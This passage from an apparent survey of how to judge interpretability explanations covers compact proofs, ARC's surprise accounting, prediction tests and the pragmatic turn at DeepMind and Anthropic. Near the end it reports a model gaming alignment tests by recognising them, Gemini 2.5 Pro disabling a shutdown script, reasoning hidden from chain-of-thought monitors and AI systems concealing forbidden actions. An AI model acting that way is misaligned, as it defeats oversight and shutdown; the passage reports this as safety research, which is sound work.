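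The method gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and its treatment of attention is still incomplete. As of 2026, researchers can automatically generate the outline of a proof for a small language model, but they can't yet obtain a guarantee about its overall performance.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a narrower guarantee. It takes a finding about one input, such as which token a head attends to most, and proves that the finding holds for all sufficiently small changes to that input. The proof doesn't have to cover every input, but it can't show how the model behaves on very different ones.

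### A short proof that nobody can follow

Even the shortest proofs for the four-number model involve about two million operations, and nobody reads them line by line. People instead understand the argument behind the program. If an AI system found both the program and the argument, a person might be able to check the result without learning anything about the model.

Gross and colleagues give an example of what an automated search for short proofs could miss. The proof that uses nearly rank-one attention needs a list of scores for the 64 numbers, but it works even if nobody notices that the scores rise steadily as the numbers go from 0 to 63. The search would not need to report this pattern, although "it attends more to larger numbers" is the most useful sentence in the human explanation.

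Gross hopes that people, or other software, could translate short proofs back into intuitions. He sees proofs as a good target for AI systems that explain other AI systems, because a convincing but false explanation wouldn't improve the score. The results so far are mixed. Replacing the direct path's values with their averages hardly changed the bound, which showed that this path depends little on the last number in the sequence. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Wu and colleagues learned more, but they did so by investigating why some of their proofs had failed.

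An unread proof can justify confidence in a model's accuracy on the inputs it covers, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the model will do under new conditions. Suppose an engineer reverses the attention scores in the four-number model, so that smaller numbers receive more attention. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict that the model will now usually name the smallest number. Someone who has only the program can rerun it on the altered model, but will learn only that the program no longer guarantees high accuracy.

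## Measuring in bits what an explanation leaves unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace the worst-case assumptions of a proof with best guesses. Jacob Hilton's ARC post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which accompanied the paper by Gross and colleagues, calls the reasoning behind such a guess a heuristic explanation and proposes a way to measure in bits how much the explanation leaves unexplained.

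### Best guesses and guarantees

In a heuristic explanation, we assume that the parts of a calculation are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, most mathematicians would guess that one in ten digits of π is a 0. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians treat the digits as random because nobody has found a pattern in them.

ARC gives a simple example of how such a guess should change with new information. The quantity to guess is the sum of 20 digits: the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates them, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the best guess for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the guess to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof, by contrast, can only use the fact that every unknown digit lies between 0 and 9.

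| Digits revealed | Best guess for the sum | What a proof can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 to 180 |
| √101 | 90.5 | 5 to 176 |
| √101 and √102 | 90 | 9 to 171 |
| Only the four largest | 106 | 34 to 178 |
| All 20 | 78 | 78 |

The guess is more useful than the guarantee for most of the calculation, but it is easier to manipulate. Someone who calculates all 20 digits and reveals only the two 9s and two 8s moves the guess to 106, far from the true sum of 78. The guarantee stays correct whichever digits they reveal. A judge who accepts a heuristic explanation therefore needs to know how thoroughly its author searched and whether they left anything out.

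Interpretability researchers already reason this way about circuits. If a curve-detecting neuron has strong connections to a later curve detector, they usually conclude that the first helps activate the second. To prove this, they would also have to rule out another neuron that cancels the effect. In a heuristic explanation, they assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

ARC has also written a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates come much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees do.

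### Two kinds of surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and a one-in-eight event has a surprise of 3. Hilton's measure adds two amounts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

The first amount counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who accepts the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

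### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It uses AND gates, which output TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, OR gates, which output TRUE if at least one is, and NOT gates, which reverse a value. In the top half, four gates combine the eight inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same layout and uses the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look randomly chosen, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

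| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Behaviour given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each input, so every TRUE costs 1 bit.

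An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time with random inputs. Once someone notices that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE has a probability of 0.75, and the 256 TRUEs take 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. Specifying the gate adds 1 bit, because it could equally well have been an AND.

The next pattern is in where the two halves have NOTs. A NOT could go in 15 pairs of places, one place from each half, including the two inputs to the final gate. Exactly one half has a NOT at each of the eight pairs closest to the circuit's inputs, while at the other seven, both halves have one or neither does. Each pair could have matched or differed, so specifying this pattern takes 15 bits.

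Corresponding gates in the first layer therefore receive exactly opposite inputs, a correlation of −1. If one of these gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposite too. If both are the same kind, their outputs are opposite half the time and identical half the time, so they are uncorrelated. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gates yet, so the two cases are equally likely and the average correlation is −0.5. The correlation halves again in each of the next two layers and is −0.125 at the final OR. The probability that both halves are FALSE is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 bits.

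Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs of gates, so stating this takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is now the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the output is no longer surprising at all.

The last step depends on noticing the pattern of NOTs, even though that pattern by itself adds 15 bits to the explanation and removes only 15.08 bits of surprise. To someone who knew about the ANDs and ORs but not the NOTs, the corresponding gates would seem to receive unrelated inputs, and the output would be as surprising as before. The total would be 1 + 7 + 106.25 = 114.25 bits, more than the 107.25 bits for noticing only the final OR. Together, the two patterns add 22 bits and remove all 106.25 bits of surprise. An automatic search that kept only steps with a clear immediate gain could stop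 at 107.25 bits and miss the real explanation.

A low total doesn't by itself show that no better explanation exists. Hilton knew there was none in this case, having chosen the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its opposite. This construction fixed 23 binary choices, the same as the number of bits in the explanation. In general, if the total surprise equals the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

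The 23-bit explanation is a proof, but other good explanations may never become proofs. For example, cryptographers design hash functions to produce random-looking outputs, and treating those outputs as random may be the best anyone can do.

### When a lookup table is good enough

Hilton applies the same measure to networks that memorise facts. A lookup table is an acceptable explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

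The dial network's table contains 144 answers, each with 12 possible values, so writing it out takes 144 × log₂ 12, or about 516 bits. The angle rule gives the right output for all but two pairs, and specifying those pairs and the network's answers for them takes about 20 bits. The rule is therefore a better explanation than the table if everything one has to check inside the network to establish the rule adds up to less than about 496 bits.

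If engineers instead trained a network to memorise 144 randomly chosen answers, no rule could shorten the list, so the table would be as good an account of the answers as any other.

### A trained network with ten parameters

It is harder to know when the explanation of a trained network is complete, because training doesn't leave a record of how many choices it fixed. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small trained networks, uses the same standard as for the circuit and defines full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. That number can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

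One network with ten parameters reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to pick the position of the smaller. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its decision depends on the sign of

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two regions include cases where the numbers are nearly equal, so there the coefficients have to be nearly equal too.

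| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 bits |
| The error rate, given all of this | About 0 bits |

The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to adjust the coefficients until they were nearly equal. But nobody measured that amount, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on a guess.

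Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, but not one with 432 parameters that reads ten. In the larger network, they worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One neuron stores the largest number read before the latest number, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the network reads 3, 1 and 5, these neurons hold about 3 and 2. ARC still counts the network as unexplained because nobody has turned these findings into an adequate estimate of its accuracy, though many researchers would call them a good start on an explanation.

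### Minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length (MDL) principle, an older method for choosing between models of a dataset. MDL selects the model with the smallest total of two counts: the bits needed to describe the model, and the bits needed to describe the data once the model is known.

Asked how the two methods differ, Hilton pointed out that they are used to answer different questions. MDL selects a model for some data, whereas surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an existing model. In the circuit example, the dataset would presumably be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This circuit describes the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with all its gates, never outputs FALSE.

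Minimum description length (MDL) is more suitable when the aim is to describe data, such as a network's activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) used it to choose between sparse autoencoders. MDL penalises a longer list of features because each active feature then takes more bits to identify.

Suppose two autoencoders have the same reconstruction error, and each feature's strength takes 6 bits to write down. One has 16,384 features, of which 10 are active at a time. Identifying each active feature takes 14 bits, so describing an activation takes 10 × (14 + 6) = 200 bits. The other has 1,024 features, of which 12 are active at a time. Identifying each one takes 10 bits, so describing an activation takes 12 × (10 + 6) = 192 bits. The second is better by MDL, even though it is less sparse. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found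 that the best features by this measure were substantial line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

This makes it harder for an autoencoder to score well by memorising, but testing whether later layers use the same features still requires an intervention.

### The choice of reference class

The count of 23 bits depends on which other circuits Hilton could have drawn. The final OR adds 1 bit because Hilton considered only AND and OR gates and treated them as equally likely. The set of alternatives is called the reference class.

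Suppose the reference class also included XOR gates and their opposites, XNOR gates. Noticing the final OR would then take 2 bits, as would each of the seven pairs of opposite gates. The complete explanation would take 2 + 15 + 14 = 31 bits instead of 23, although the circuit hasn't changed.

The effect on the intermediate step is larger. With four kinds of gate, each layer shrinks the correlation between the two halves to an eighth of its previous value instead of a half. The pattern of NOTs would still take 15 bits to describe but would save only about a quarter of a bit, so adding it would raise the total from about 108 to 123 bits. The complete explanation is clearly the best under either reference class, but the ranking of the two partial explanations reverses.

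Hilton acknowledged that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and that the problem remained unsolved. ARC would like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, perhaps including subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise probabilities. Until someone finds a principled choice, anyone who reports a total in bits needs to state the reference class, and a judge should give little weight to a ranking that changes under another reasonable class.

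### Competing with sampling

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a test that avoids counting bits. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an estimate based on a network's structure can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

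Such an estimate has to be mechanistic, a term that ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it means never assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a circuit has 20 input bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would rise only to about 0.0001, because it would change only for the 100 inputs tried, out of about a million.

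This seems unreasonable, and the estimate is badly wrong if the circuit always outputs 1. ARC replies that in this case there must be a short explanation of why it always does, and that the estimate will be right once someone supplies that explanation. The rule is meant to keep people from trusting a network just because it behaved well on the inputs they happened to test.

An explanation could pass this test by simply stating the average. ARC therefore requires it to help with a randomly chosen question c about the network. If sampling could afford N runs, the requirement is

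$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\Big]$$

Here M is the network, θ its weights, x a random input and π the explanation, which can't be much longer than the weights. G is the estimate, and the right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling. An explanation that gives good answers to questions nobody had in mind when writing it comes much closer to understanding than one that only fits a single known number well.

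The best results so far concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron turns negative values into 0, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation doesn't require running the neuron, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. The full method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their activations depart from a bell curve.

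Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same amount of computation, their best methods had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. In networks with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for polynomial activation functions and any fixed depth, their method beats sampling when the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough.

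Random weights contain no learned structure, so these networks need no explanation beyond the weights themselves. The results show that best guesses can be accurate when there is no learned structure to find, but they give little evidence about whether ARC can find and use the structure in a trained network. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights.

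ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. It has also developed fairly general methods for other random problems. In 2026 it launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks. ARC says that even matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be "a major research breakthrough".

### Finding the explanation

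ARC's programme depends on two claims, which its executive director set out in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every regularity in a calculation has a good explanation. The director considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found such explanations eventually. The second is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training it. The director puts the chance of this at less than 50%, and the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

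Cryptography gives a reason for doubt, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in the same way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* sets out a version of this plan that should take at most about as much computation as the training itself.

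How to record that structure is still unclear. One ARC researcher, who was not speaking for the whole organisation, wrote in 2026 that this part of the programme contained "a lot of half-baked thoughts". ARC didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and the researcher said continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

ARC also doesn't require the estimate to check whether the explanation is true. It argues that a procedure doesn't need this check if it explains networks accurately on average over many training runs. That may be reasonable if the judge runs the procedure, but average accuracy offers much less protection if a developer supplies the explanation and could have chosen which facts to include, as in the example with the four largest digits.

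### Facts that come from the data

A circuit made of gates contains everything needed to explain its behaviour, but a language model doesn't. For example, the reason a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" is in American politics rather than in the weights. An explanation therefore has to assume some facts of this kind. But if it can also assume, as a fact about the data, that "the model behaves well when asked to", it explains nothing that a safety reviewer wants to know. One former ARC researcher thought this problem was the most likely to make the whole programme fail.

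ARC's current answer is to require a mechanistic explanation for every claim about the model, because training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people and may have shaped them to deceive people. Researchers can still learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimised it in this way. For example, they could use samples to estimate how often people ask for help with homework, then work out from the weights how the model would respond.

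This works in simple cases, such as when the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. Researchers can then estimate the centre from samples and calculate the rest, which is more accurate than averaging the network's outputs on those samples. No such formula describes ordinary text. ARC had spent very little time on the problem by 2026, but now sees it as a series of specific technical questions.

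### Explanations that nobody can read

The measure doesn't require a person to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks could be as long and as incomprehensible as the networks themselves. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimates. ARC says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

The number of bits measures how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, but finding out whether a person can use the explanation to predict what the network will do requires a test with people. This difference is easy to miss in Hilton's circuit because its best explanation fits in one sentence: the bottom half is the opposite of the top half. A list of the same 23 matches without that sentence would have the same total surprise, but most readers would learn far less from it.

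## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict and correct the model

Researchers can test whether an explanation is usable by giving it to people along with a task. In a prediction test, people say what the network will do with a new input, or after an engineer changes something inside it. In a test of use, they try to find or repair a fault. Replacing the people with AI models is much cheaper, but an explanation that helps a language model won't necessarily help a person.

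Both tests need a comparison. If people who know nothing about the dial network can predict the effect of turning an angle as well as people who know the angle rule, the rule hasn't helped. A test of whether an explanation helps people find a fault should compare it with the easiest other method that might find the fault, such as reading what the model writes.

### Predicting which part of a picture matters

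*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a prediction test on people. A feature visualisation is a synthetic picture that shows what a unit in an image network responds to. A program makes it by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Photographs that activate the unit are easier to collect, but they can mislead. A dog's eye nearly always appears with the rest of its face, so the photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to. Synthetic pictures were supposed to isolate the feature that causes the activation.

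If they do, someone who has seen them should be able to predict what happens when part of a photograph is hidden. The experiment worked like this:

1. Choose a unit in InceptionV1 and a photograph that activates it strongly.
2. Make two copies of the photograph. In one, cover the square patch whose loss lowers the activation most. In the other, cover the patch whose loss lowers it least.
3. Show a participant nine reference images for the unit, then the two copies.
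4. Ask which copy activates the unit more.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Five groups of 50 crowdworkers took the test, and the groups differed only in the reference images they saw. Each worker answered 18 questions. The paper's two lead authors also took the test, to show how well people who knew the task could do.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
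| Photographs that strongly activate the unit | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images. Either way, all four kinds of reference image helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over ordinary photographs. Over 18 questions, the gain from 60% to 67% is about one more right answer.

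Even that gain looks smaller next to two simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy with the less varied patch covered, such as a piece of blue sky, scored 63%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored the same.

Some of the questions were hard for reasons unrelated to the explanations. The two copies sometimes activated the unit almost equally, and people did better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size may also miss the part of the picture that matters. But the groups faced the same questions, so these difficulties can't explain why the synthetic images helped no more than photographs. A likelier reason is that a feature visualisation shows only what activates a unit most. The participants had to judge how far the response falls when something is missing, and as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, knowing the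 extremes of a function usually isn't enough to describe it.

People's accuracy also varied widely between units. They did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is any good.

### Letting a language model make the predictions

Newer prediction tests often use a language model as the judge. Zaman and Srivastava included one such test in their 2025 comparison of faithfulness metrics, but faithful and unfaithful explanations often received the same score. Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions in November 2026, and these did much better, at least when a judge model only had to distinguish a neuron's passages from random text.

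The study described three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role in the network. A neuron might respond strongly to so many things that no short description covers them. Or a description might be too vague to predict when the neuron is active and how strongly. The prediction tests were meant to rule out such vagueness.

These tests, like feature visualisations, are most informative about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on the model when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where the descriptions are most precise. This partly answers the objection that describing extreme activations isn't enough, since a description can ignore weak activations without losing much if they matter little.

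Repeating the occlusion test on text would still be useful. A tester could ask judges which of two words, when deleted from a passage, lowers the neuron's activation more. One judge would get the description, another would get nine raw passages that activate the neuron, and a third would get nothing. In the picture experiment, comparison with the group given raw examples suggested that the synthetic images were unnecessary, and the same comparison could suggest that a written description is unnecessary too.

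### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, leads the argument for this change. The podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress on practical tasks. Shlegeris had suggested judging methods on such tasks after his experience with causal scrubbing.

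The team calls its real goal a "North Star". Because this goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet, researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. They should ask beforehand whether success on the proxy would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and keep asking how they could succeed on it without getting closer. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model plans more carefully.

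Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, and steering (adding a fixed direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour). They hold research on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because it can end up explaining quirks that newer models don't share. Many of the best-known circuit studies, including the indirect-object one, are about such models.

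Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for practical tasks, since plain steering had worked better there than more complex methods.

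The result shows that the 0% couldn't be trusted, which was the practical question. But the 8% isn't the model's true rate of misalignment, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test and may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

In another investigation, the team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking inside the model. Gemini was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. They predicted that ranking the instructions would stop it from disabling the script. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always allowed the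 shutdown.

This is a successful prediction about an intervention, made with the method that takes the least effort. But a model that mildly prefers to keep running, and gives way to a firm enough order, would also have complied. To separate the two explanations, the team could replace the shutdown with a harmless interruption that also leaves the problems unfinished. A confused model should resist that about as often as it resists shutdown.

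### Where sparse autoencoders helped

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would turn any activation into a list of readable features. The team scored them on reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. New designs reduced the error, but it remained well above zero, and nobody could say what the reduction allowed researchers to do.

Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from practical tasks. In one, they tested whether a probe that can use only a few readable SAE features works better on unfamiliar kinds of input than an ordinary probe, which can use everything in an activation. They expected it to, because it should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training examples, but it generally did no better.

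| Task | Result with SAEs |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs unlike the training examples | The expected advantage mostly failed to appear |
| Unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from a model | Poor |
| Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests | No better than plain steering |
| Finding out whether a model represents which people and things it knows about | Useful |
| Discovering a goal that researchers had hidden in a model | Useful |
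| Discovering that a model plans ahead | Useful |

In the first three tasks, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so they could collect examples of it and use them to train a probe or find a steering direction. An SAE, by contrast, learns its features without any information about which ones will matter. The other three tasks required finding out what to look for. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovering the unexpected, but not useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into them.

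A poor result on a practical task means that a reviewer shouldn't accept a good reconstruction score as evidence that an SAE's features will be useful for a particular job. It doesn't show that the features are false, because a correct list of features could still do worse than a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples of the one thing being tested.

### What Anthropic's team now works on

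A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into readable components, and now prioritises work that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main practical aims are to notice misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

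Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect activations could catch some of what the text leaves out. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

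The other reason is a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. Detecting the behaviour doesn't answer those questions, so investigators still need explanations.

The two teams approach this differently. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking an open-ended project after about two weeks and dropping it if it shows no signs of progress. Lindsey told them that practical tasks help confirm a result at the end but are not especially helpful along the way. His team usually starts with a puzzling behaviour and tries everything until it finds out what is going on.

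Others think researchers are moving away from the goal of full understanding too soon. Cammarata argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the prospects for explaining whole networks may be far better than the field believed.

### Useful without being understood

An alarm that sounds whenever the dial network receives 10 with 11 or 11 with 11 would catch both of the network's errors and nothing else. The alarm is more useful than the angle rule for catching these errors, but it doesn't explain why they happen. If further training causes the errors to occur on other pairs instead, the alarm will still sound for the old pairs and miss the new ones.

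Probes have the same weakness, because a probe trained on examples of a fault may learn to detect something that merely accompanies the fault in those examples. It can then fail when the model, its users or its tasks change, and people may need it most at those times.

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that practical tasks will crowd out the search for understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but under the pragmatic approach the results have to compete with those of methods that use only inputs and outputs. Researchers will then continue with whatever performs best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving their scores.

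Its main example is natural language autoencoders. It says they fail by both standards because nobody can trace a sentence to a part of the activation, and because the text may falsely report the thoughts a monitor is looking for. The first criticism is fair, but the second is less convincing, since AI auditors did better with these tools than with others in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

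A commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have found them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they think too many researchers already prefer it because it is more satisfying.

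### What a claim of understanding has to predict

The best reply to these critics is that a claim of understanding with no practical consequences can't be checked. If two explanations lead people to expect the same results from every input, every change to the network and every attempted repair, no experiment can show that one provides more understanding than the other. Anyone who claims to understand a model should therefore be able to name a result that would prove them wrong.

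Nanda and colleagues say that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that might fail, so the consequence doesn't have to be a better product or a safer model. They also describe an exercise in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it.

They argue that someone who proposes a new method should show that it beats simpler ones, while someone who claims to understand a behaviour should make correct, nontrivial predictions. By the second standard, the angle rule doesn't have to catch errors as well as the alarm does, which answers much of the complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*.

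The choice of prediction still matters, because the alarm and a real explanation of the errors would do equally well on the network's usual inputs. The explanation is more useful only when the tester retrains the network or changes something inside it, since someone who knows the cause can work out where the errors should now occur. A benchmark that uses familiar inputs therefore can't support a claim of understanding, even if the task is practical.

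### What prediction and compression leave out

*Evaluating Explanations* offers a wider list of qualities to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take them from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how probable an explanation makes the data its author already had. A prediction test measures fruitfulness, which is how probable the explanation makes data the author hadn't seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness.

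Another virtue is the ability to connect separate findings. They call it co-explanation and define it as

$$\text{co-explanation}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \cdots \times P(x_n \mid E)}$$

where x₁ to xₙ are the findings and E is the explanation. Unification is the same quantity averaged over the data that might have occurred.

Suppose a language model continues repeated surnames in novels and repeated variable names in computer code. One explanation is that the habits have separate mechanisms, each of which had a 50% chance of forming during training. Another is that the same induction heads, which had a 50% chance of forming, produce both habits. Each habit has a probability of 1/2 under either explanation, but the probability of both together is 1/4 under the first and 1/2 under the second. The first explanation therefore has a co-explanation of 0 bits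 and the second has 1 bit.

The explanations would score equally on a test that covers each habit separately. A researcher could distinguish the explanations by ablating the heads responsible for continuing surnames and checking whether the model still continues variable names.

Measuring compression can also fail to reveal the connection if researchers measure each explanation separately. If ten circuits each take 1,000 bits to describe, and 900 of those bits describe the same heads, the separate descriptions total 10,000 bits, but a joint description that covers the shared heads once takes only 900 + 10 × 100 = 1,900 bits.

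A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that no small edit would improve it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If adding "and sometimes tornadoes" makes the neuron's description 20 bits longer but the observed activations only 5 bits less surprising, the addition is an ad hoc fix for a few awkward cases. If it makes the activations 50 bits less surprising, the original description left out a real part of what the neuron responds to.

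The last virtue is an appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether cataloguing a model's features is very different from naming the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. A catalogue can help someone predict what each listed feature will do, but a law about how networks form features could also apply to a network nobody has catalogued.

They use the virtues to assess four methods:

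| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which groups similar inputs or activations and treats one as typical | Simple and testable | Gives no causes, and usually isn't very accurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data, with one list of features for many activations | Too easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention, and describe causes | Rarely connect different behaviours or appeal to general laws |
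| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together, and usually require a causal explanation | No known way to get informative bounds for much larger models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs especially promising, but Jaburi also worked on the proofs for group operations, and the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The comparison is also uneven, because a compact proof tests an explanation found by another method, such as circuit analysis. They give no fixed weights for combining conflicting virtues into one score.

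## Relying on an explanation in a safety case

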